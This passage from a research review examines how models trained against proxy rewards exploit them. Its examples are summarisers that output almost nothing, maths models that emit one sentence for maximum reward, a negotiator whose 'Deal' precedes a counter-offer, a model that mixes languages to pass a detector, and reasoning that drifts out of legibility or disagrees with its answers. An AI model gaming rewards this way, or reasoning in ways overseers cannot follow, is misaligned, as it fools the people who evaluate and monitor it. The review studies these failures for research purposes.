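| BLEU | Overlap | 26.4 | 17.6 |

The improvement also appeared in the other learned metrics, but not in expert evaluations. Experts marked the errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs, and judged the translations chosen with MetricX-QE to be worse than ordinary output. Choosing with other single metrics did not improve quality overall either, and some of them led to significantly worse translations in particular languages.

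The learned metrics agreed because they miss the same errors. In one Chinese text, a customer asks whether an order has been sent, and the seller replies that it hasn't, but that it can go out that afternoon. Optimizing for two of the metrics produced a translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. XCOMET-XXL gave this translation a perfect 1.000, while the expert marked a serious accuracy error.

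*Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) found the same split in English–Chinese translation, where choosing outputs with a learned metric always lowered the overlap scores. It also tested two language models as judges on Chinese–English translation. Choosing outputs with either judge raised that judge's own ratings but worsened the results on every translation metric. When learned and overlap scores disagree, there is reason to have people evaluate the outputs, because good paraphrases also lower BLEU and the disagreement alone doesn't show which score is right.

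### Rewards that make it pay to say nothing

Some quality scores are high for texts with almost no content. Pang and colleagues trained a summariser with a reward model that scored summaries for faithfulness to their source articles. More than 90% of the resulting summaries had at most two tokens (words or pieces of words). A summary that short can hardly contradict its source, and the reward model's training data contained no summaries shorter than seven tokens.

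Scores for written reasoning can have the same effect. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on competition mathematics, with rewards from a *process reward model*, which scores the steps of a solution. With one such reward model, which scored a solution by its worst step, the language model learned to write one sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop. These responses received the maximum reward but solved no problems.

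Training on a second process reward model, which estimated the chance of success, produced elaborate solutions instead. The reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. To find out how much of the gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had the solutions to a separate set of problems reworded without changing the mathematics. The average reward was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after training, and 0.472 after rewording. Style accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The remaining 57% came from content that the reward model scored highly, most of which was wrong.

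In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer yes-or-no legal questions, using a reward based only on case citations, legal jargon and length. Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, mainly because the share of responses with a properly stated answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%.

Sahoo and Shenk argue that the best strategy under such a reward is to avoid giving an answer. Their proof assumes that a long text can contain the same citations and jargon with or without an answer. But then both texts get the same reward, so leaving out the answer gains nothing. The length limit is a more likely cause of the collapse. Responses could have at most 256 tokens, the answer had to come last, and the reward continued to increase with length beyond that limit. Average length grew from 136 tokens to about 250, so many answers may have been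 cut off. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge this possibility and suggest testing the trained model with a higher limit.

Sahoo and Shenk ran the training only once, and the model started out no better than guessing, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether legal reasoning suffered. It does illustrate a risk in monitoring, because the score they had designed to detect text that only looks lawyerly used the same three features as the reward. After training, nearly every response scored close to the maximum, so the score could no longer separate good responses from bad.

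### Mixed objectives and distance penalties

One remedy is to keep likelihood in the objective. Paulus and colleagues minimized a weighted sum of two losses:

$$L_{\text{mixed}} = \gamma\,L_{\text{reward}} + (1-\gamma)\,L_{\text{likelihood}}$$

The second term favours text that resembles human summaries, which seldom contain fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has." Readability rose to 7.04 and relevance to 7.45, both slightly above likelihood training alone. ROUGE-1 was 39.87, so the system kept a little over half of the gain from training on ROUGE. Paulus and colleagues give no margins of error, so the recovery in readability from 4.18 under ROUGE training alone is much more certain than the small advantage over the 6.76 from likelihood training alone.

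Mixing in a likelihood term doesn't guarantee an improvement. Google's translator used one during refinement, and its ratings did not change. Pang and colleagues add that likelihood is also flawed, because very short or repetitive texts can be highly probable. Choosing the term's weight, like choosing when to stop training, requires a measure of quality other than the proxy.

A related remedy penalizes the generator for departing from its starting model, as measured by KL divergence. Pang and colleagues used this penalty in their translation experiments, but the ellipses and repetition still appeared. Repetition persisted even with a strong penalty.

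A rough calculation shows why a small habit can slip through. Suppose that 1% of the starting model's translations contain an ellipsis. Raising the share to 75% requires a KL divergence of at least

$$0.75\,\ln\frac{0.75}{0.01} + 0.25\,\ln\frac{0.25}{0.99} \approx 2.9$$

The ellipsis experiment multiplied the divergence by 0.1, so the penalty for the ellipsis habit would be about 0.29. The reward was a sum over words, and one extra ellipsis could add nearly 1 to it. A penalty large enough to prevent this would also discourage many useful changes.

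Guo and colleagues restricted the choice of words more directly. During training, their system could continue a caption only with four-word sequences that occurred at least five times in human captions. This cut the average number of possible next words from over 9,000 to 56 and eliminated the bad endings. In 1,000 comparisons on 200 images, people preferred the restricted system's caption 400 times and the unrestricted one's 251 times, with 349 ties. CIDEr fell from 105.7 to 102.0, but the unrestricted system scored only 100.8 with its dangling phrases removed. Replacing the fixed list with a neural language model that ruled out improbable words brought CIDEr back to 105.9, also without any bad endings. Both restrictions target faults that are rare in human text, so they would not prevent a fluent mistranslation.

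### Better scores

Another approach is to repair the score itself, as Liu and colleagues did by adding two checks to MetricX. The first gives the minimum reward to any output in the wrong language. The second matches words in the source with words in the translation, and rewards translations that neither omit nor add much. This table gives averages for translation from seven very different languages, with length measured over the whole test. xCOMET is another learned metric, and its scores here count wrong-language outputs as failures.

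| Reward | BLEU | xCOMET | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 15.73 | 65.73 | 83.0 |
| MetricX and language check | 12.38 | 70.84 | 79.1 |
| MetricX, language check and word matching | 18.11 | 70.25 | 65.2 |
| Human reference | – | – | 62.0 |

With only the language check, the learned metric rose while BLEU fell below its starting value, as Kovacs and colleagues also found. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall in BLEU to translations that add material. Word matching brought the length of the translations close to that of the reference and raised BLEU by almost six points, but lowered xCOMET by 0.6. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model that was not part of the reward, also scored the final system higher than the starting model (67.03 against 57.25 out of 100).

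Combining metrics also helped in the experiment by Kovacs and colleagues, who ranked the 128 candidates by each of several metrics, both learned and overlap-based, and kept the one with the best average rank. Experts found these translations significantly better than ordinary output, which they had not found for translations chosen by any single metric. A bad translation that scores well because of one metric's weakness usually ranks lower on others. Two of the metrics, for instance, gave lower scores to the translation about the out-of-stock item.

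Choosing a metric for its agreement with human judgements is also sensible, but only as a first step. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) reused the ratings that Paulus and colleagues had collected. Compared with ROUGE, a language model's score tracked readability better but relevance worse, and scores based on question answering tracked both better. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) tested how well various scores predict which of two translations people prefer. CometKiwi, a three-year-old translation metric with only 550 million parameters, roughly equalled newer reward models on German and beat them on Chinese. But these tests use outputs that had not been optimised against the scores being tested. The Sudoku reward model also did very well on such a test.

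Pang and colleagues therefore recommend repeatedly collecting ratings of the generator's latest outputs and retraining the reward model on them. This corrects the errors that training is currently exploiting, but it is expensive, especially for translation, where the raters may have to be bilingual or professional translators.

### What readers notice and what they miss

Researchers can score a parser against a treebank because the sentences already have reference trees. A newly generated sentence has no reference tree, and a tree would not reveal everything wrong with it. For example, a parser could give an ordinary tree to "The many persons have been able to conduct attention" because the subject, verb and object are in the usual places, but a reader sees at once that the sentence makes no sense.

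Ratings are most informative when they score grammar and meaning separately. In Chinese–English translations of user reviews, experts gave ordinary output 0.51 penalty points for fluency and 1.23 for accuracy. Choosing translations with MetricX, a learned metric, lowered the fluency penalty to 0.22 but raised the accuracy penalty to 2.36. This improved the English but made it less faithful to the Chinese, whereas training on ROUGE and CIDEr had damaged grammar. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found benefits from choosing with a single metric because older translation systems still had room to improve in fluency.

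Readers miss errors they cannot check. If a translation of "I saw the man with the telescope" gives the telescope to the wrong person, someone who reads only the translation will find nothing odd. Google's developers observed that even their bilingual raters did not always understand the sentences well enough to rate them accurately. Kovacs and colleagues had only one rater for each translation, so they could not measure how often raters would disagree. In the legal experiment, the trained model cited a case called *Boxx v. Long* five times. The name looks plausible, and only a search of a case database could establish whether the case exists.

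Raters can also miss a fault they weren't asked about. The model trained on the mixed objective wrote in its summary of the motor-racing story that "Button was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain". The sentence is readable and about the right people, but it is false, and ratings of readability and relevance don't directly measure truth.

Other faults are visible only across many texts. A rater has no reason to object to an ellipsis in one translation, so the problem goes unnoticed until someone counts the ellipses and finds them in three quarters of the output.

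## Systems rewarded only for success at a task

CIDEr and MetricX are flawed, but they score the text itself. Some systems are instead rewarded only for what their text achieves, such as a good deal in a negotiation or the right answer to a mathematics problem. The wording can then change in any way that doesn't affect the result. It often moves away from ordinary language, a change researchers call *language drift*.

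### Agents that talk to each other

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 dialogues in which two people bargained over a few books, hats and balls. Each person had private values for the items, totaling ten points. A neural network learned to imitate the dialogues, then bargained with a copy of itself and learned through REINFORCE from the points it won. When both copies kept learning, their messages diverged from human language. Lewis and colleagues therefore froze one copy and made one supervised update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement updates.

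A little algebra shows why two learning agents can drift. Suppose that a sender turns what it observes, $o$, into a message $s(o)$, and a receiver $r$ acts on the message. Let $c$ be any one-to-one recoding of messages, such as swapping *hat* and *ball* throughout. If the sender applies the recoding and the receiver undoes it,

$$r\bigl(c^{-1}(c(s(o)))\bigr) = r(s(o))$$

and the pair earns exactly the same reward. Task success can't distinguish English from its recodings, just as likelihood can't distinguish two grammars that make a corpus equally probable. If the receiver is frozen, a sender that swaps the words loses points at once.

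But a frozen partner has its own weaknesses. Reinforcement learning raised the negotiator's average score against the frozen model from 5.4 to 7.1, but its average against people fell from 4.7 to 4.3. The negotiator won slightly more in the deals it closed with people, but they walked away more often. Negotiators trained or programmed to maximise their score tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which worked better on the model than on humans.

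The perplexity of human messages under the negotiator rose only from 5.47 to 5.86, and Lewis and colleagues warn that this rise may reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse English. Their strongest negotiator, which also planned ahead, had an odd habit of opening with "Deal" or "I agree" and then making a counter-offer. Each sentence was good English, but *deal* no longer meant agreement.

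### French to German through English

Bargaining has no correct wording to compare with. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, chose a task that does. One network translated French image captions into English, and another translated that English into German. The first network's reward was the probability that the second gave to the correct German caption. Human English captions existed too, but the networks never trained on them. This made it possible to score the English messages and the German output separately with BLEU:

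| Training on the task | English messages | German output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| German translator only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both translators | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, with a reward for probable English | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both, with rewards for probable English and for matching the image | 23.65 | 27.87 |

Training both translators more than halved the English score. Training only the German translator achieved about three quarters of the improvement in German without any drift. The two constrained systems produced better German than the unconstrained one, so in this experiment better German did not require drift. Part of the constrained systems' advantage may come from the extra text and images used to calculate the added rewards.

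In one example, the human caption was "an old man wearing a black jacket is looking on the table". The unconstrained message began "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated *table* six more times. The German translator still produced a sentence about an older man in a black shirt. The model also used *punk* for *child*, writing it 15 times for 35 captions that mentioned a child, although no training text had linked the two words.

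A reward for English that was probable under a language model improved the messages' grammar more than their meaning. Lee and colleagues measured how often the messages contained the words of a reference translation. With this reward, the rate rose from 22% to 55% for *to*, but only from 38% to 39% for nouns. The language model was also a proxy that training could exploit, and the messages filled up with quotation marks, which are common in the language model's training text but rare in captions. For the man in the black jacket, the message produced with the reward was nearly grammatical but left out the colour *black*, which the garbled message had kept. The German translation left it out too.

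### Measuring drift and slowing it

*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of drift. In *structural* drift, grammar disappears, as when "is it a cat?" becomes "is cat?" In *semantic* drift, words change meaning, as *punk* did. In *functional* drift, an agent's words stop matching its actions, as when it agrees to one trade and then makes another.

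A repeat of the French–German experiment used three measures of the English messages. BLEU against the human captions measured drift in general, and the messages' probability under a separate language model measured structure. The measure of meaning was how often a program could pick the right image out of twenty from the message alone. Training on the task alone raised the German score by 11.32 points but lowered English BLEU by 10.2, and the other two measures also worsened. Limiting the length of the messages reduced the loss in English BLEU to 6.0 points.

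Their remedy, *seeded iterated learning*, works in cycles:

1. A copy of the current system, the *teacher*, trains on the task for a while and drifts a little.
2. The original, the *student*, practises imitating the teacher's messages, but only briefly. It picks up regular patterns more easily than odd ones, so some of the drift is lost.
3. The student becomes the starting point for the next cycle.

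This raised the German score by 12.6 points and kept the English score at its original level. In most cycles, the student's English was more probable than its teacher's. When Lu and colleagues stopped the cycles and returned to ordinary task training, the English score dropped sharply while the task score kept rising, so the method had limited drift without removing its cause.

A simpler remedy is to also train on human translations, much as Paulus and colleagues did for summaries. With a small weight on the human text, the English still drifted. Larger weights prevented the drift, but the German score ended 0.9 to 3.6 points below that of seeded iterated learning. *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) reports that the mixed method can collapse late in training, while seeded iterated learning lowers the probability the model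 assigns to human-written text. The paper combines the two methods to reduce both problems.

### Reasoning models that mix languages

Large language models now often write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is in effect a message from the model to itself, so training changes the writer and the reader together, as it did when both negotiators kept learning.

The Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded one such model, R1-Zero, only for answering correctly and for putting its reasoning and answer in marked places. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

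The training method sampled 16 responses to each question and compared each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

If only the answer counts and 4 of the 16 responses are correct, each correct response gets $A_i = +1.73$ and each wrong one gets $-0.58$. Every word in a response gets the response's value, just as the steps in building a latent tree share one value, so a stray Chinese word in a correct solution gets the same value as the step that solved the problem. DeepSeek penalised distance from a reference model, but very weakly, and replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so small changes could add up over the 10,400 steps of training.

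For the next model, R1, DeepSeek began with thousands of examples of readable reasoning and added a *language-consistency reward*, the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the intended language. To test the reward's effect, it trained a 7-billion-parameter model, much smaller than R1, with and without it. Language consistency gradually declined without the reward but stayed stable with it. The reward left mathematics results comparable and coding results slightly lower.

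*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that R1 still mixed languages despite the reward. It also found that models did significantly better on questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese when forced to reason in Latin or Chinese script. The paper suggests that mixing may be a useful adaptation, but the result mainly favours reasoning in a language the model knows well. A model can do that without mixing languages, for example by answering an Arabic question entirely in English.

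### What a consistency reward costs

The changes are much larger when the user's language is neither English nor Chinese. In *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics questions in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. They treated each line of reasoning as a step, removed the formulas, and identified the language with the standard program langdetect. The table shows percentages for a 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over the five languages. The last column is the share of responses that are correct and have at least 90% of their steps in the question's language.

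| Training | Steps in the question's language | Correct | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of example reasoning | 82.9 | 20.6 | 6.9 |
| Then reward for correct answers | 1.0 | 32.9 | 0.0 |
| Then reward for correct answers and language | 93.3 | 26.8 | 20.2 |
| M-Thinker | 86.4 | 35.2 | 23.4 |
| Progressive code-switching | 97.5 | 33.0 | 32.3 |

Rewarding only correct answers raised accuracy by 12 points, but the model almost completely stopped using the user's language. Adding a small language reward brought back the user's language but lost about half of the accuracy gain. *Think Natively* (2025), which introduced M-Thinker, had reported the same shift towards English. Without M-Thinker's language reward, accuracy improved and the model answered every question in English.

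Wang and colleagues' method, *progressive code-switching*, avoided most of the loss of accuracy. They translated 30% of the lines in English reasoning and trained the model to imitate the mixture. During reinforcement learning, a correct response earned a bonus of 0.1 if a large enough share of its steps was in the target language. The required share started at 10% and rose gradually to 95%, increasing each time the model had mastered the current level. With the 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy matched that of training on correct answers alone. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it was about two points lower. When they rewarded the share of target-language steps directly, without the gradual schedule, the model switched languages sooner but its accuracy suffered. The loss of accuracy from making reasoning readable thus depends heavily on how developers train for it.

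### Passing the language detector

A language-consistency reward is itself a proxy, and training can exploit its errors. In principle, DeepSeek's version is easy to inflate with padding. If 10 words in 100 are Chinese, the score is 0.90, and adding 100 English words raises it to 0.95 without removing any Chinese.

Wang and colleagues found a real case when they reproduced M-Thinker, whose language reward depended on how langdetect classified the whole response. The model answered a Thai question about decimals in lines that switched between Thai, English and Chinese, sometimes within a phrase. The final answer was correct, and langdetect classified the response as Thai with a probability above 0.999999.

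A simpler system with the same kind of whole-response check mostly wrote in the right language. M-Thinker also had a reward from a judge model that assessed how well its reasoning aligned with English reasoning. This reward encouraged the model to keep its English and Chinese habits, and its responses still passed the detector if they included enough Thai. A weakness in one reward may therefore do no harm until another reward encourages the model to exploit it.

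The gaming also shows up when the standard becomes stricter. Wang and colleagues varied the share of target-language steps that a correct response needed in order to count:

| Method | 80% of steps | 95% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| M-Thinker | 38.2 | 22.9 |
| Reward for correct answers and language | 31.6 | 27.2 |
| Progressive code-switching | 37.9 | 34.3 |

M-Thinker looks like the best method at the looser threshold, although the comparison is biased towards progressive code-switching, which was rewarded in training with the same step-by-step score that the evaluation uses. A model could score well by packing its English into one very long line. Wang and colleagues checked for this and found that progressive code-switching's longest lines were longer than other methods' in most of the languages. However, a separate language model detected mixed languages in only 0.7% to 1.6% of those lines,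 so this was rare if it happened at all. None of these checks tests whether the Thai is grammatical.

### Reasoning that people cannot follow

Reasoning can stay in one language and still be unreadable. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reproduces a fragment that the evaluation group METR found in the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5, which includes the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions." Milder drift is more common, and one of the paper's examples is "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge.

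Sullivan and Koller offer a theory of why this happens. For a question $x$, they compare the human distribution $P$ over reasoning $z$ and answers $y$ with the model's distribution $\pi$, and define drift as the average KL divergence between them. They prove that a reward for correct answers allows unlimited drift, that imitation of a fixed data set does not, and that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. They conclude that developers can't keep reasoning readable without losing performance.

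The proof doesn't support that conclusion, because the definition counts answers as language. For each question, drift splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, \pi) = \mathrm{KL}\bigl(P(z)\,\|\,\pi(z)\bigr) + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\Bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(P(y \mid z)\,\|\,\pi(y \mid z)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Suppose a model's reasoning is distributed exactly like human reasoning, so the first part is zero. If people then answer correctly 90% of the time and the model 99.9% of the time, the second part is 0.37, and all of this measured drift comes from the model making fewer mistakes. The second part grows without limit as the model's error rate approaches zero.

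Sullivan and Koller accept that the divergence can come entirely from the answers. They reply that human reasoning on very hard problems is usually wrong, so a model that wrote like people and still answered correctly must have changed what the words mean. But the model could instead write correct reasoning in plain English. That would count as drift because few people would produce such reasoning, even though anyone could read it.

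Their experiments are more informative. Reinforcement learning caused more drift than supervised training on tasks that the original model could not already do. Separate runs from the same model and data also drifted in different ways, as expected if the reward doesn't determine the wording.

Measuring legibility is harder than identifying a language. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) scores reasoning on its length, its repetition and how often it changes course. It also tests whether a weaker model can successfully continue from part of the reasoning. These scores capture how easy reasoning is to use, but a short, garbled text could do well on the first three. The weaker model is also an imperfect substitute for a human reader. Sullivan and Koller cite work that compressed text into a form people can't read, with little loss for language models.

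Fluent reasoning may not reveal how a model reached its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measured the importance of a reasoning step by generating many continuations with and without it and comparing how often they succeeded. The researchers then trained a model to predict importance from the text. Its performance improved considerably on incorrect responses but remained far from the maximum on correct ones.

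### Answers that do not follow from the reasoning

Rewarding correct answers also does not ensure that they follow from the model's reasoning. In *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on multiple-choice questions about images and videos. On the mathematics benchmark MathVista, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 70.4%, while the share of answers that agreed with the reasoning fell from 85.2% to 81.3%. On the video benchmark MMVU, agreement fell from 82.3% to 79.7% and accuracy fell by half a percentage point.

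A language model judged the agreement. Human experts checked 50 examples from each benchmark and found differences in the same direction, but these amounted to two or three examples. Huang and colleagues found the opposite direction in a different test, where they shuffled the options and supplied the same reasoning. The model stuck to its answer more often after reinforcement learning than before (49.8% against 31.4% on MMVU).

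Lucky guesses explain little of the mismatch. In a related model, 18.4% of responses to MMVU combined correct reasoning with a wrong answer, and only 2.5% combined wrong reasoning with a correct answer. The responses in the larger group earn no reward for correctness, so the model isn't exploiting the reward in those cases. Huang and colleagues added a reward for giving the same correct answer after shuffling, which improved agreement and accuracy on both benchmarks.

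When a model reasons in a formal language, software can check the structure of its reasoning directly. Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025), in *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to solve school mathematics problems by writing Prolog, a programming language of facts and logical rules. They wanted programs that people could audit. The basic reward depended on a correct result, Prolog syntax and the response format. A richer reward also depended on the program's structure and its similarity to a reference solution, and it penalised writing the answer straight into the code.

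They called a program structurally valid if it defined at least one rule of its own and contained at least one arithmetic constraint. The model could try each problem up to 20 times, until a program produced a number:

| Prompt asks for | Reward | Accuracy (%) | Structurally valid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered steps | Basic | 89.87 | 1.60 |
| Numbered steps | Richer | 83.73 | 89.60 |
| A review of the reasoning | Basic | 88.53 | 1.33 |
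| A review of the reasoning | Richer | 87.73 | 91.47 |

With the basic reward, the model reasoned in English and used Prolog only for the final calculation. The programs ran and gave correct results, but there was almost nothing in them to audit. Mellgren and colleagues describe a trade-off between accuracy and auditability that varies widely in size. With the prompt that asked for a review, auditable programs solved 3 fewer of the 375 problems, a drop of 0.8 percentage points. With numbered steps and only one attempt per problem, the drop was 21 points.

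### Is the odd text useful?

Odd wording might be a useful shorthand that helps the model solve problems. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 study by Jose in which frontier models wrote illegible passages inside otherwise valid reasoning, and removing those passages considerably reduced performance. This suggests that the passages help the models, but deleting a passage removes its content as well as its strange wording. If a plain-English version of the passage restored the accuracy, the benefit would come from the content rather than the wording.

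The shorthand explanation doesn't fit the translation agents well. Their messages became so long and repetitive that Lee and colleagues had to cap the length, and agents constrained to stay closer to English did better at the task. Switching from Thai to English is useful to the model, but it isn't shorthand, and an English speaker can still read the result.

Odd wording might instead be a harmless side effect of training, which strengthens every word in a successful response, including words that contributed nothing. This would explain why separate runs drift differently and why DeepSeek's consistency reward lowered mathematics performance so little. It can't explain why models rewarded only for correct answers moved to English in all five languages that Wang and colleagues studied. This consistent shift suggests that reasoning in English earned more reward.

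A passage can be bad English and still help the model, so whether drift is a loss of linguistic validity is a separate question. For example, *punk* worked well for the German translator but would mislead any person who read the message.

### What finished models can show

Studying a finished model can show how often it mixes languages and whether people can follow its reasoning. This is enough to decide whether to rely on the reasoning, but it seldom reveals what caused the drift. DeepSeek attributes R1-Zero's mixing partly to its base model, which was trained on text in several languages. Bilingual people also mix languages, so some of the model's mixing may imitate human text.

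*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* found that the smaller models DeepSeek derived from R1 mix languages more than the models they were built from when the question is in neither English nor Chinese. DeepSeek made the smaller models by supervised training on 800,000 examples, without any reinforcement learning, so they probably learned to mix languages from those examples. An observer who knew only that these are reasoning models might wrongly blame reinforcement learning.

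The experiments that identify a cause changed one thing and kept everything else the same. Lee and colleagues froze the English translator, and DeepSeek trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with and without the language reward. Outsiders can't run such comparisons on a commercial model because they don't have its earlier versions or its training data.

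## Tests of grammatical knowledge in language models

Most language models output text rather than parse trees, so researchers cannot score their analysis of a sentence against a treebank. They must infer a model's grammatical knowledge from the probabilities it assigns to sentences or from its internal states. Both methods work on trained models but require access to those probabilities or states. Companies seldom reveal them, so most of this research covers models that anyone can download.

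### Comparing two sentences

A minimal-pair test checks which of two sentences a model finds more probable. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, created the standard English collection. One of its pairs is "The cats annoy Tim" and the ungrammatical "The cats annoys Tim". The model's probability for the first sentence is

$$p(\text{The}) \times p(\text{cats}\mid\text{The}) \times p(\text{annoy}\mid\text{The cats}) \times p(\text{Tim}\mid\text{The cats annoy})$$

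The first two factors are the same for both sentences, so the last two decide the result. Two imaginary models might give them these values:

| Model | Verb | Probability of the verb | Probability of *Tim* | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | annoy | 0.0004 | 0.002 | 8 in 10 million |
| A | annoys | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 2 in 10 million |
| B | annoy | 0.0001 | 0.006 | 6 in 10 million |
| B | annoys | 0.0002 | 0.002 | 4 in 10 million |

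Both models pass, but model B assigns the wrong verb a higher probability and passes only because of the word after it. Warstadt and colleagues therefore also tried a *one-prefix* method, which compares only the verbs. The two methods gave similar results overall, but Transformer-XL did much worse at agreement when whole sentences were compared, so later words must often have outweighed the higher probability it gave the correct verb.

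BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, which a program generated from linguists' templates. Twenty people judged each of five pairs from every set. The majority chose the intended sentence in 96.4% of pairs, and individuals did so in 88.6% of their judgements. These were the first results, in percent, where guessing would score 50:

| | All pairs | Subject–verb agreement | Polarity items | Islands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
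| 5-gram model | 61.2 | 60.3 | 45.5 | 57.2 |
| LSTM | 69.8 | 80.1 | 51.7 | 46.6 |
| GPT-2 | 81.5 | 89.0 | 78.9 | 70.6 |
| People | 88.6 | 90.9 | 88.1 | 84.9 |

The 5-gram model, a trivial baseline, predicts each word from the four before it. Polarity items are words such as *ever*, which is wrong in "The truck has ever tipped over". Islands are parts of a sentence that a question word cannot move out of.

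Newer models have closed much of the gap. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on syntax in language models. The best BLiMP results in the review match or exceed human performance in 7 of 11 categories. *BLiMPPI* (2026) tests polarity items in 33 languages, and Google's Gemma-3-27B averages 97.9% on it.

According to *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023), BLiMP's template-based sentences often vary little in structure and describe implausible events. Warstadt and colleagues had anticipated the complaint about implausibility. "Sam ran around some glaciers" is odd, but its ungrammatical partner is equally odd, so the comparison is still fair. Uniform structure is a more serious problem, because a model might handle one template well and fail on the same rule in sentences with a different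 structure.

If the two sentences differ in length or use words of different frequency, the comparison can go wrong for reasons unrelated to grammar. Popa, Feroiu and colleagues (2026), in *BLiMP-RO*, a Romanian collection, correct for both with a score called SLOR:

$$\text{SLOR}(s) = \frac{\log p(s) - \log p_u(s)}{|s|}$$

Here $p_u(s)$ is the probability the sentence would have if every word appeared at its overall frequency regardless of context, and $|s|$ is the sentence's length.

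### Does lower perplexity bring better grammar?

Training lowers perplexity, so developers would like to know whether grammar improves with it. Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, tested this with 34 suites of sentences that were stricter than BLiMP's pairs. One suite uses "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home". People stumble at *found* because they have taken *kicked* for the main verb. They stumble less if *forgotten* replaces *kicked*, or if the sentence says "who was kicked". A model passes only if three things hold:

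- *found* is less surprising after *forgotten* than after *kicked*;
- *found* is less surprising after *who was kicked* than after *kicked*;
- adding *who was* helps more with *kicked* than with *forgotten*.

Guessing passes about 25% of items across the suites.

Hu and colleagues trained several kinds of model on 1 to 42 million words of news. One was an RNNG, a network that builds a syntax tree as it predicts words and is trained on trees from a parser. Its perplexity was worse than an ordinary LSTM's at every corpus size (69.6 against 57.1 on the largest), but its average grammar score was clearly higher. Model type affected the grammar score more than corpus size did.

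GPT-2 had the best perplexity and the best grammar scores on the two larger corpora, which seems to support using perplexity as a measure of grammatical knowledge. But its vocabulary of word pieces came from a much larger corpus, and when Hu and colleagues gave it whole words instead, its grammar scores dropped sharply while its perplexity stayed good.

Warstadt and colleagues found that LSTMs learn different parts of grammar at very different rates. They trained the models on increasing amounts of Wikipedia, and average perplexity fell from 595 with 125,000 words to 53 with 64 million. Each doubling of the text added about 6 points of accuracy on agreement between pronouns such as *themselves* and the nouns they refer to, or about 56 points over the nine doublings. Accuracy on islands rose by only 0.4 points per doubling, or about 3 points in total.

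Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner comparison because perplexity hardly varies among their models. In *GiLT*, they trained a language model that links words into a graph while it predicts text, then trained five more versions, each without one feature of the graph. All six had a perplexity of 14.9, but their scores ranged from 73.8 to 79.7 on the suites of Hu and colleagues and from 74.5 to 76.5 on BLiMP. The perplexities are upper estimates, so the true values may differ slightly, but a developer could not use the reported figures to identify the model with the best grammar scores.

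Across a wider range of models, better predictors do tend to score higher on grammar tests. In *QFrBLiMP*, Beauchemin, Veilleux and colleagues (2025) tested 77 models on 1,761 pairs from an official guide to Quebec French and found that accuracy rose with the logarithm of model size. The review by Graichen and colleagues found that larger models and those trained on more text generally had higher BLiMP scores. Popa and colleagues gained about 9 points for every tenfold increase in Romanian training text. Increasing model size or training data usually lowers perplexity, but these studies did not vary perplexity itself.

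Model size does not reliably predict grammatical accuracy across languages. On Popa and colleagues' 508 hand-written items, a Romanian model with 124 million parameters scored 90%, while a multilingual model with 9 billion scored 82%. In *BLiMPPI*, Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 14 billion parameters did about as well as tiny models trained on 100 megabytes of a single language. The content of the training text seems to matter as much as the amount.

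This is similar to the results for induced grammars, where likelihood helped to discard failed runs but not to choose among good ones.

Perplexity is also a poor measure of the quality of a single text. In an example from *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a continuation full of repetitions had one of the lowest perplexities, while a well-formed one that used the word *carrot* to describe a sound had the highest.

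### When two grammar tests disagree

If perplexity cannot rank similar models, a developer might use a grammar test, but the choice of test can change the ranking. Huang and colleagues compared their models with a Transformer-XL baseline and Pushdown-LM, which tracks a constituency tree. PAS, DM and PSD are three schemes for links based on meaning, and DP uses ordinary dependency trees. The BLiMP scores come from every tenth sentence pair.

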